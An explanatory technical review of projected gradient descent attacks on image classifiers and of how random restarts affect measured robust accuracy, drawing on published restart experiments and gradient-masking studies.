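# Random restarts in gradient attacks on image classifiers, and whether they help against text models

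## Gradient attacks, random starts and restarts

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The standard case is a photograph with slightly changed pixels. A person still sees a cat, but an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, labels it a dog. In 2013 two groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found such inputs by following the model's gradients, according to an overview of attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025). A gradient measures how the model's error would respond to a small change in each part of the input.

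A gradient attack can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists. Researchers therefore often run the attack several times on the same image, each time from a different random starting point, and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. They disagree about how many more adversarial examples the extra runs find. The search is even harder for text, because the altered input must consist of words.

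### One step of the attack

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. Few real attackers know that much, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming that they do, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse is not true.

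The attacker also needs a limit, since otherwise replacing the cat with a picture of a dog would count as a success. For images, the usual limit is that no colour value of any pixel may differ from the original by more than a number ε. The images that satisfy this rule form a box around the original, called the l-infinity ball of radius ε. A typical ε for small colour photographs is 8 on the common scale from 0 to 255. Papers often rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and write 8/255. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the box has 3,072 dimensions, too many to search exhaustively.

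Attackers guide their search with the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an input. They usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

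xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its correct class, θ is the model's parameters and L is the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓ L, has one number for each colour value. The step size is α, and Proj moves the result back into the box if it has left it. Although the method is called gradient descent, it ascends the loss, which is the same as descending on the negative of the loss.

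With ε = 8 and α = 2, a colour value of 120 in the original image may range from 112 to 128. If it is currently 127 and its gradient is +0.003, raising it would raise the loss a little. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so the value goes up by the full step of 2, to 129. This is outside the allowed range, so the projection returns it to 128. Another value, originally 60 and now 57, has a gradient of −0.4. It goes down by 2 to 55, which is within its range of 52 to 68. A value of 1 with a negative gradient would go to −1, which an image file can't store, so the attack sets it to 0. All 3,072 values change this way at once, and then the attacker computes a new gradient at the new image.

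Projecting onto the l-infinity ball therefore only requires clipping each value separately. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes the change to the image as max(−ε, min(δ, ε)), where δ is the change that the step would have produced. Projection is this simple only for continuous inputs such as pixels. Words have no intermediate values, so attacks on text need another kind of projection.

PGD is still the usual attack for testing the robustness of image classifiers. The 2026 paper *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* describes PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for l-infinity robustness.

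### Random starts, restarts and longer runs

The update formula does not specify x₀, the image before the first step. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that x₀ can be either the original image or a random point in the box. The second option is called a random start. In the l-infinity case, the attacker usually changes each colour value by an amount drawn uniformly at random between −ε and +ε. Without a random start, PGD is nearly identical to an older attack, the Basic Iterative Method.

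A restart is another full run on the same original image from a new random start in the box. The attacker discards the point the earlier run reached and keeps only the record of whether that run succeeded. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes this as two nested loops, where the outer loop draws a starting point and the inner loop takes the steps from there. If the aim is only to make the model err, the attacker can stop at the first error.

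Taking more steps makes each run longer without changing where it starts. This helps when a run ended before it had finished climbing, and Carlini and colleagues suggest checking for this by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often. Once a run has settled on a peak, more steps add nothing. Because the loss tends to level off after a few steps, Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack by its number of steps.

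The number of steps, the random start and the number of restarts are usually separate settings. *MemLoss* (2025) uses an ε of 8/255, a step size of 0.01, 40 steps and 5 restarts, which comes to 200 gradient computations for an image on which every run fails. In SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for a library of attacks, the number of steps and the random start are settings of the attack, and a loop around the attack sets the number of runs. A user can therefore turn on the random start and still run the attack only once.

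Papers use the word "restart" in different ways. Mądry and colleagues count one run as 1 restart in their results. By this convention, which is the usual one, "20 restarts" means 20 runs in total. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) uses "Random-Restart" for the single random displacement at the start of PGD. Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's variant of PGD, "restarts" within a single run by resuming from the best point found so far in that run when it reduces its step size.

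### Why the end point depends on the start

With the model held fixed, the loss is a function of the image, and its graph over the box is called the loss surface. A neural network's loss surface has many local maxima, points where any small change to the image lowers the loss. An attack that follows the gradient moves uphill from wherever it starts, so the loss it reaches can depend on the starting point. If the surface were concave, like a single smooth dome, an attack with small enough steps would reach the same loss from any start, and restarts would waste computing time.

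Gowal and colleagues use a constructed example to show that even a linear classifier can have this problem. The input is a single number x, which the attacker can change to any value between x − ε and x + ε. The classes are 0, 1 and 2, and the correct one is 0. The classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest. Their loss is the margin, which is the higher of the two wrong logits minus the correct one. The classifier is wrong exactly when the margin is above zero.

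Towards the right end of the interval, the logit of class 1 gains on that of class 0 but never overtakes it, while towards the left end the logit of class 2 does overtake it. The margin therefore rises in both directions from the middle. A run that starts in the left half climbs to x − ε and succeeds. A run that starts in the right half climbs to x + ε, where the model is still correct, and more steps would not move it from there. With a uniformly random start, the attack succeeds with probability one half.

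The same picture holds in 3,072 dimensions. PGD's steps are deterministic after the random start, as Durgule (2026) points out in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, so each starting point in the box leads to one end point. For a given image, model and settings, the chance p that a single run succeeds is therefore the share of the box, by volume, from which the climb ends in an error. In the toy case p is 0.5. For a real image nobody can see the regions, and p may be anything from 0 to 1.

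Determinism also means that an attacker who starts every run from the original image gets the same result each time, unless something else changes, such as the loss.

The shape of the loss surface depends on the model, and above all on how it was trained. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack produces. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the parameters to lower the average of these worst-case losses. NIST counts the method among the few defences that have held up, though it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs. Restarts are mainly of interest on adversarially trained models, because the first run against an ordinarily trained classifier tends to succeed on nearly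 every image, leaving few for later runs to attack.

Other defences make attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes gradient masking as the case where the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Croce and Hein show that this can happen without an elaborate defence. Multiplying all logits by a large constant leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, but moves its probability for the chosen class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow. A new start does not help where the gradient vanishes throughout the box. It may help where masking has instead made the loss surface jagged, with many small peaks where PGD can get stuck. This is one reason why a model's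 response to restarts can help diagnose what is wrong with an evaluation.

### Counting what the runs break

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. It is an upper bound on true robustness, because the attack may have missed an adversarial example for some of those inputs. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a change that makes the model err. The two add up to 100% only if they are computed on the same inputs. Many researchers attack only the images that the model originally classified correctly, whereas robust accuracy normally counts the whole test set.

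An attack that is run several times needs a rule for combining the results. The any-run rule counts an input as broken if at least one run succeeds on it. Durgule calls this "worst-case selection per example", and Carlini and colleagues recommend the same per-input count for combining different attacks. Suppose two runs attack the same ten images, and one breaks images 1 to 4 while the other breaks images 3 to 6. Each run has a success rate of 40%, so their average is also 40%, but the any-run rate is 60%. Averages over runs are also common, and they estimate how well a single run does, with less noise. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports average success over several runs in its main results and has a separate test that starts PGD from three random points per input.

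With the cross-entropy loss, choosing the run with the highest loss for each image can discard a success that the any-run rule would count. SecML-Torch offers a routine that chooses runs this way. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the model's decision depends on whether another class has a higher probability. Liu and colleagues give an example with two altered versions of one image. In the first, the model assigns 30% to the correct class and at most 20% to any other, so the attack fails, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the model assigns 35% to the correct class but 57% to a wrong one, so the attack succeeds, with a loss of only 1.057.

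Under the any-run rule robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as runs accumulate. Write A₁ for robust accuracy after one run and Aₖ for robust accuracy after k runs. The share of survivors broken is

(A₁ − Aₖ) / A₁

that is, the fraction of inputs surviving the first run that later runs break. It can tell a different story from the plain difference in percentage points. A fall from 50% to 45% means that later runs broke a tenth of the survivors. A fall from 10% to 5% is also five points, but there the later runs broke half of them. Papers differ in which figure they give and in how they count runs, so comparisons between them need care.

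### The chance that k runs succeed

If one run breaks an input with chance p, it fails with chance 1 − p. Independent runs all fail with a chance equal to the product of their separate chances of failing, which for k runs is (1 − p)ᵏ. At least one succeeds with chance

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the toy case of Gowal and colleagues, each run succeeds with probability 0.5, so the chance that at least one of two runs succeeds is 1 − 0.5² = 75%. The runs can safely be treated as independent as long as the attacker draws a new random starting point for each one and changes nothing else, since the starting point is then the only source of randomness.

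The formula holds for one input at a time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive it for repeated attempts by language models at a task, then average over tasks as a separate step. Predicting how many images k runs will break likewise requires computing 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for each image with its own p and adding up the results. Averaging p first and applying the formula once gives the wrong answer.

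Suppose that 500 of 1,000 test images survive a first run. For 400 of them, p is 0 because no starting point leads to an error. For the other 100, p is 0.05. Twenty more runs break each of these 100 with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the attacker can expect to break about 64 images. With a hundred more runs instead of twenty, the expected number is about 99. The average p over all 500 survivors is 0.01. Using this average in the formula would predict 91 broken images after twenty runs and 317 after a hundred, although only 100 can be broken.

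| Further runs | Images broken, each with its own p | Prediction from the average p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 64 | 91 |
| 100 | 99 | 317 |
| 500 | 100 | 497 |

The two columns agree for a single further run, so the mistake cannot be detected from the total after one run. For two or more further runs, the prediction from the average p is always too high if the images differ in p, because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p grows. Images with a high p soon have no more successes to add, and images with p = 0 never add any.

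The success rate of the first run is an even worse guide. In the example, that run broke half of the 1,000 images. It removed most of the images that were easy to break, so those that remained had a lower average p than the full set. By contrast, if p were 0.5 for every image, only about one in a million would survive twenty runs. Even a much milder spread than the one in the example slows the attack considerably. If the values of p in a test set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one run again breaks half the images, but k runs leave a share of 1/(k + 1), or about one in 21 after twenty runs and one in 101 after a hundred. Schaeffer and colleagues trace this slow decline to the items with very small p. Each item's chance of surviving falls exponentially, but the average falls far more slowly if enough items have p close to zero.

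If p is exactly 0, either the box contains no adversarial example or it contains some that no start leads to. Restarts cannot distinguish these two cases, and a moderate number of restarts cannot distinguish either from a small positive p. An image with p = 0.05 needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of being broken, and an image with p = 0.001 needs about 3,000. After twenty failed runs, the second image looks the same as one that no run can break.

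## The view that extra restarts change little

If nearly every starting point leads to a peak of about the same height, a hundred runs do little better than one. The main evidence for this comes from Mądry and colleagues, in the paper that proposed training models against PGD. Functions with many local maxima are usually hard to maximise, so earlier researchers had treated the loss as if it were linear, which reduces the attack to a single step. Mądry and colleagues instead measured how much the starting point matters.

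### A hundred thousand starts per image

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports an experiment on five images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and five from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The experiment ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the box of allowed perturbations around each image, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. It used both an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one. In each case the final losses were close together, with none far above the rest. They were much lower on the adversarially trained network.

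The end points of two runs were typically about as far apart as two random points in the box, and their changes to the image were nearly at right angles to each other. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dropped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The loss surface therefore has many separate peaks of similar height scattered across the box, and the runs did not all reach the same one.

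From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, will find much higher peaks than PGD does. They therefore called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If they are right, a model trained to withstand PGD also withstands every other gradient attack. They compared this to modern cryptography, where a cipher only has to withstand attackers with limited computing time. They conceded that isolated, much higher peaks might exist, but argued that gradient attacks would rarely find them, since so many random starts had not found any. They also saw no benefit from restarts during training, because each pass through the training data already attacks the same image from a new random start.

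Theory supports only part of the conjecture. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that PGD ends close to a local maximum of a squared-error loss if the network is wide enough and the allowed change to the input is small enough. The required width grows with the number of input values to the power 5/2. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 500 million, which must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorem also doesn't compare the loss at different local maxima, and restarts are useless only if those losses hardly differ.

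### Similar losses, different decisions

Mądry and colleagues also counted how many more images their adversarially trained MNIST network misclassifies when the attack is run more times. They set ε = 0.3 (pixel values range from 0 to 1) and measured the network's robust accuracy for two run lengths.

| | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty runs lowered robust accuracy by 2.8 points more than one run did with 40 steps, and by 2.5 points more with 100. In both cases the later runs broke about 3% of the images that survived the first, which is little for twenty times the computation. Other single-run gradient attacks gave results close to PGD's, as the conjecture predicts. Robust accuracy was 92.7% under an attack that aimed at a specific wrong class and 94.0% under one with a different loss. However, the gain looks larger when measured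 by the number of images broken. The network classified 98.8% of the unaltered images correctly, so one run of 40 steps broke 5.6% of the test set and twenty runs broke 8.4%, or 50% more.

Restarts can fool the model on more images even when every run ends at nearly the same loss, because the loss does not always determine the model's decision, as in the example from Liu and colleagues. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the model is right. A loss above 2.30 means that the correct class has less than a tenth, so another class must have more and the model is wrong. Between these values, the decision depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other nine classes.

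Suppose that every run on some image ends with the correct class at between 48% and 52%, and that a single rival class has almost all the remaining probability. The final losses then lie in a narrow range, between 0.65 and 0.73, but some runs succeed and others fail, so restarts help on that image. They don't help if the final losses all lie below 0.69, where every run fails, or all lie above 2.30, where every run succeeds. If losses are tightly concentrated, restarts should therefore help on only the few images whose range of final losses crosses the decision boundary. The MNIST results fit this. The loss experiment covered only five images per dataset, so it could easily have missed such images. If 3% of images were of this kind, five drawn at random would include none 86% of the time.

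A more recent comparison of losses and decisions, by Durgule, is weaker than it looks because it combines results from two values of ε. Durgule attacked two adversarially trained classifiers of clothing images. At ε = 0.1, the models had similar average final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, and similar robust accuracies, 72.98% and 75.26%. The gap of nearly 60 points in robust accuracy that Durgule compares with these losses comes from attacks with ε = 0.2.

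### Restart curves since 2019

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a form of adversarial training to train a network on the CIFAR-10 training set plus 500,000 unlabelled images. They attacked it with up to 20 runs of 40 steps under the any-run rule. Robust accuracy was 62.7% after two runs, 62.5% after four and 62.3% after twenty. They give no figure for one run. Step size mattered as much as the extra runs. With five runs of 40 steps, doubling the step size from 0.01 to 0.02 raised robust accuracy by half a point.

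In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) used up to 100 runs of an attack on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their own model processes an image in sixteen steps, selecting which part to focus on at each step. They compared it with a conventional network, ResNet-152, and with DENOISE, a network built to filter noise out of its internal features. All three had gone through adversarial training. The attack allowed changes of up to 16/255 and aimed to make the model predict a specific wrong class, picked at random for each image.

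These results are seven years old, but a recent restart curve has the same shape. *MemLoss*, which proposes training networks partly on adversarial examples saved from earlier in training, reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 52.23% with 1 run of 40 steps, 51.94% with 5 runs, 51.86% with 10 and 51.82% with 20. The next table compares the curves, using the 1,000-step runs for ImageNet.

| Data and model | Fewest runs | 10 runs | Most runs | Survivors broken |
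|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled images (2019) | 62.7% (2 runs) | 62.4% | 62.3% (20 runs) | 0.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 (2019) | 37.41% (1 run) | 36.51% | 35.75% (100 runs) | 4.4% |
| ImageNet, DENOISE (2019) | 43.57% (1 run) | 41.91% | 41.37% (100 runs) | 5.0% |
| ImageNet, sixteen-glance model (2019) | 46.74% (1 run) | 46.09% | 45.78% (100 runs) | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, saved adversarial examples (2025) | 52.23% (1 run) | 51.86% | 51.82% (20 runs) | 0.8% |

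In every row, the first ten runs account for more than half of the total drop. One run would have been enough to estimate robust accuracy to within a few points for any of these models.

On ImageNet, longer runs were a better use of computing time than extra runs. One run of 1,000 steps needs as many gradient computations as ten runs of 100 steps, but it broke more images on all three models. It reduced ResNet-152's accuracy to 37.41%, compared with 39.37% for the ten shorter runs. Extra runs worked better on the *MemLoss* network. Twenty runs of 40 steps reduced robust accuracy to 51.82%, while a single run of 1,000 steps reduced it only to 52.10%, no lower than a run of 500 steps did.

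*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) offers an explanation for why an attack can stop making progress. On images that withstand the attack, PGD with a fixed step size often returns to a point it has already visited. Because its steps are deterministic, it then repeats the same loop forever, and only a new start could still fool the classifier.

Restarts seem to matter even less for judging which of two models is more robust, which many researchers care about more than the exact figures. The three ImageNet models kept the same order at every number of runs and both run lengths. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* compares image models that use a newer attention mechanism with models that use the standard one. Three random starts per image raised the attack success rate on both kinds of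 model, but those with the newer mechanism remained more vulnerable. Some of the rise may come from how successes were counted, because the main results average over runs.

Recent papers often use restarts to check their main result. *QShield* (2026), which evaluates classifiers that combine quantum and conventional computing, runs most attacks once but runs two variants of Auto-PGD three times to see whether the worst case has converged. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which tests navigation policies, takes the worst of five restarts to check that weak attacks have not distorted its ranking.

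### What a flat curve leaves open

All the models with flat curves were adversarially trained, which lowers the peaks that PGD finds, so PGD should behave well on them. Extra restarts reduce accuracy far more on other models, including some that were adversarially trained. Carmon and colleagues mention one whose robust accuracy fell from 57.4% to 52.9% when an attacker used 1,000 restarts, though the lower figure was measured on only a tenth of the test set. They warn that many more restarts might have lowered their own result too.

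Twenty runs are too few to rule out a larger effect from many more restarts. On the *MemLoss* network, the last ten runs lowered robust accuracy by 0.04 points, or four images out of 10,000. At that rate, another 980 runs would lower it by another 3.9 points. The rate should slow, but four images are too few to estimate well how quickly.

A flat curve also describes only the attack that produced it. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four different attacks, broke more images than five runs of PGD on all six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that *MemLoss* compares. The gap ranged from 2.3 to 5.5 percentage points, several times what twenty runs gained over one on that paper's restart curve. The choice of attack can also change the order of two models, even if the number of restarts does not. Under five runs of PGD, a network trained with the MART method came out ahead of one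 trained with the TRADES method, by 52.71% to 51.72%, but under AutoAttack it fell behind, by 47.22% to 48.84%.

Zoran and colleagues found a similar gap with another gradient attack, which counts against the conjecture that PGD can stand in for all gradient attacks. They replaced PGD's fixed steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step to earlier gradients. A single run of 250 Adam steps reduced their model's accuracy to 36.83%, while a hundred runs of 1,000 PGD steps had reduced it only to 45.78%. Adam's advantage is smaller if an attack counts as successful only when the model predicts the intended wrong class. Adam then succeeded on 27.00% of the images, and one run of 1,000 PGD steps succeeded on 24.91%.

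Requiring a target class made a much larger difference. DENOISE still classified 41.37% of the images correctly after a hundred runs that each aimed at one random class, but only 7.5% after a 200-step attack with the same ε that accepted any wrong class. Zoran and colleagues preferred random targets because an attack without a target can succeed just by making the model confuse two similar dog breeds. But their restart curves don't measure how often the models withstand attacks that accept any wrong class.

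Even in an untargeted attack, random starts can fail to direct the search towards different wrong classes. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) illustrates how a run can follow its first gradient towards one wrong class and miss another whose boundary is closer. If the model's logits are nearly the same at every random start, later runs are likely to miss the closer class too.

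*MemLoss* interprets its flat curves for both steps and restarts as a sign that the network does not mask its gradients. But an attack also stops improving when the gradients are useless throughout the box. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) shows this with a test that needs no restarts. When ε spans the whole range of pixel values, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so robust accuracy should be zero. Yet PGD and two related attacks did not reduce it to zero on a small network, and one of them left 16% of the images correctly classified.

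An attack that needs no gradients, usually SPSA, can reveal the same problem. SPSA estimates the slope of the loss from the model's outputs at nearby points. It did worse than PGD on Zoran and colleagues' models, as it should if the gradients are informative. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), however, reports that SPSA lowered the robust accuracy of one family of classifiers well below the level that white-box gradient attacks had reached.

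## The view that many restarts are needed

The flat restart curves all come from adversarially trained networks. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) tested networks trained with two defences that need less computation. The reasonably good robust accuracy of these networks fell almost to zero once the attacker tuned PGD and ran it up to 10,000 times per image.

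### Two cheap defences

Adversarial training with a 40-step attack takes roughly 40 times as long as ordinary training. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed two alternatives that take hardly longer than ordinary training. Both add a penalty on the logits to the usual training loss and don't need an attack.

Clean logit pairing (CLP) picks two unaltered training images at random and penalises the squared difference between their logits. The images usually belong to different classes, so the penalty pushes the network to give images of a 3 and an 8 similar logits, while the usual loss pushes it to distinguish them. Logit squeezing (LSQ) penalises large logits on each image separately. Logits of 10 for the correct class and 0 for the others give the same decision as logits of 1 and 0 but a much higher penalty, so the network learns to keep its logits small.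 Kannan and colleagues combined both penalties with random noise on the training images. On MNIST, the noise alone raised robust accuracy from nearly 0 to about 25%.

Kannan and colleagues' LSQ network reached 86.4% robust accuracy on MNIST against one 40-step run of PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. CLP did slightly worse than LSQ. Kannan and colleagues considered these results competitive, given how little computation the methods need.

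But neither penalty directly lowers the loss at the worst point in the box, as adversarial training is meant to. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around test images along two random directions and found that both penalties can fill the loss surface with local maxima. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) also found that squeezing combined with noise makes the gradients smaller. PGD uses only the signs of the gradients, so smaller gradients alone would not stop it, but it can get stuck at local maxima.

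### Better steps, then more runs

Kannan and colleagues had not released their CLP and LSQ networks, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. They attacked 1,000 random MNIST test images with an ε of 76.5 on the 0–255 scale, equal to the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used. The usual settings were 40 steps of size 2.55 per run. They then searched for better settings and used 200 steps of size 50, first in one run and then in 10,000 runs under the any-run rule.

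They also tested adversarial logit pairing (ALP), Kannan and colleagues' main proposal, which penalises the difference between an image's logits and those of its adversarial version. The last column of the table gives the share of images that survived the first run but were broken within 10,000 runs at the better settings.

| Training method | 40 small steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 1 run | 200 large steps, 10,000 runs | Survivors broken |
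|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 86% |
| LSQ | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 87% |
| ALP, usual loss on unaltered images only | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 5% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 5% |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% | 9% |

Better step settings and restarts contributed about equally to the drop in the LSQ network's robust accuracy. The settings lowered it by 31.6 percentage points and the restarts by a further 34.0. For CLP, the drops were 33.3 and 25.0 points. An evaluator who tuned the steps but ran the attack only once would still have measured 39% robust accuracy for the LSQ network.

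The usual settings were weak partly because the steps were short. Forty steps of 2.55 cover at most 102 units, but the box is 153 units wide, so a run that starts near one side cannot reach the other. Steps of 50 can cross the box in four moves and jump over narrow peaks. Mosbach and colleagues changed the size and number of steps together, so the table does not separate the two effects.

Restarts lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 4.7 points. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had lost about 2.5 points after 20 runs, so 500 times as many runs less than doubled the drop. These results support the view that extra restarts change little for adversarially trained networks on MNIST.

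These results fit less well with the idea that restarts don't change which of two models looks more robust. Under a single run, the network that combined adversarial training with ALP looked more robust than the one with adversarial training alone, whichever step settings the attack used. After 10,000 runs, that advantage was gone and the network was 2.3 points behind. The gap is only 23 images out of 1,000, so the new order is uncertain.

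On colour images, where Mosbach and colleagues used only 100 runs, the step settings mattered more. With an ε of 16, twice the usual value for CIFAR-10, the LSQ network's robust accuracy fell from 27.0% to 7.0% with better steps and to 1.7% with restarts. The CLP network started at only 2.8% and ended at 0.0%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 16.0% to 7.6% and then 6.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, one run with better steps was enough to bring both CLP and LSQ below 2%. Restarts mattered more for an ALP network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Better steps lowered its accuracy from 31.8% to 10.0%, and 100 runs lowered it to 3.6%, so the restarts broke almost two thirds of the images it had still classified correctly.

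### Images that only rare starts break

Mosbach and colleagues also recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on individual MNIST images, using the CLP network. On some of these images, only a few starting points led to a high loss, whereas Mądry and colleagues had found tightly concentrated losses in a similar experiment. The network always misclassifies an image when the loss is above −ln(0.1), or about 2.30.

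The share of runs beyond the line is an estimate of p, the chance that a single run succeeds. This estimate may be too low, because some runs with a smaller loss may also succeed. Suppose one run in 1,000 crosses the line and no other run succeeds. The chance that at least one of k runs breaks the image is then 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 2% for 20 runs and more than 99.9% for 10,000.

Even 10,000 runs leave some doubt about whether the surviving images can be broken. An image with a p of 0.0003 has a 95% chance of being broken within that many runs, so the 50 images that survived on the LSQ network probably have a smaller p, or a p of zero.

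Mosbach and colleagues give robust accuracy on MNIST after 1 run and after 10,000, but not in between, so the results don't show how many runs the evaluation needed. The histograms show that some images need a great many runs, but a few hundred might have broken most of the others.

The number of restarts needed also depends on the attack. *Square Attack* (2019) proposes a method that needs no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and uses the model's outputs to decide which changes to keep. On Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST networks, one run with at most 20,000 queries to the model reduced robust accuracy to 6.1% for CLP and 2.6% for LSQ. With PGD, an image that survives 10,000 runs of 200 steps takes two million gradient computations, and *Square Attack* calls so many restarts computationally prohibitive. PGD with restarts did better on the CIFAR-10 network with LSQ, where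 100 runs left 1.7% robust accuracy, compared with 7.2% after one run of Square Attack.

### A pre-trained network after 1,000 runs

Restarts can also matter for an adversarially trained network, such as the one Carmon and colleagues mention. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained that network adversarially on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then for five more passes on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone. Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered the accuracy only to 57.2%, so the attack seemed close to its limit.

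Marius Mosbach then tested the network independently with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and robust accuracy fell to 52.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues published this figure in an appendix, noting that evaluations with random restarts were not yet standard. The figure was still 7.1 points higher than that of the ordinary adversarially trained network, but that network had been tested only with the weaker attack.

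The outside test used only 1,000 images. In a random sample of that size, chance alone can move a figure near 53% by about three points in either direction, so the true effect of the restarts could be anywhere from little more than one point to seven. Comparing 1 run with 1,000 runs on the same images would give a much more reliable estimate, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not report a single-run result for the subset. Mosbach and colleagues' MNIST figures also rest on 1,000 images, but a fall of 34 points is far too large to be due to chance.

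### What a large gain reveals

If restarts help a lot against a model without internal randomness, the result depends heavily on where the attack starts, so the loss surface must be irregular, with some regions that lead to an error and others that trap the attack. A single run does not give a trustworthy estimate of such a model's robust accuracy. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree, and the share of survivors that restarts break roughly indicates how severe this kind of masking is. On MNIST, that share was 86% or more for the two low-compute defences and 5% for adversarial training.

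Restarts can expose gradient masking that a comparison with SPSA, which estimates slopes from the model's outputs, misses. SPSA left 44.8% robust accuracy on the CLP network and 54.1% on the LSQ network. One run of PGD with the better step settings reduced accuracy further on both, as it should if the gradients are informative. An evaluator who relied on this comparison would have found nothing wrong, yet restarts then broke more than four fifths of the surviving images.

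When robust accuracy falls steeply as restarts are added, the final figure may also be too high. *Square Attack* gives an example using Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained against l-infinity changes but tested here on changes within a straight-line (l2) distance of 2.5 from the original image. PGD left 69.2% robust accuracy after 1 run, 51.3% after 10 and 36.0% after 100, while one run of Square Attack left 2.4%. The gains from restarts were a correct sign of a problem, but most of the images that survived 100 PGD runs still had adversarial examples.

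Gains from restarts are harder to interpret if a model makes random choices when it classifies an image. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested one such classifier that misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, fifty attempts on the same unaltered image would have a 92% chance of producing at least one error. If an attack counts as successful when any run succeeds, many restarts would therefore make this model look fragile even if its loss surface were smooth. Classifying each supposed adversarial example several more times would show whether the attack or chance had caused the error.

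### Why a small gain does not prove robustness

Adding restarts can barely lower accuracy when every run has the same weakness. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* argues for LSQ using a CIFAR-10 network that kept 52.30% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD with an ε of 8. Nine restarts lowered this only to 49.86%, a loss of about 5% of the images that had withstood the attack, which is typical of adversarially trained networks. But raising the number of steps to 1,000 lowered it to 40.94%, below the 45.84% that the paper lists for an adversarially trained network under 20 steps. Restarts did lower the accuracy of Hendrycks and colleagues' network, while longer runs barely affected it. An evaluator therefore has to vary both the number of restarts and the number of steps.

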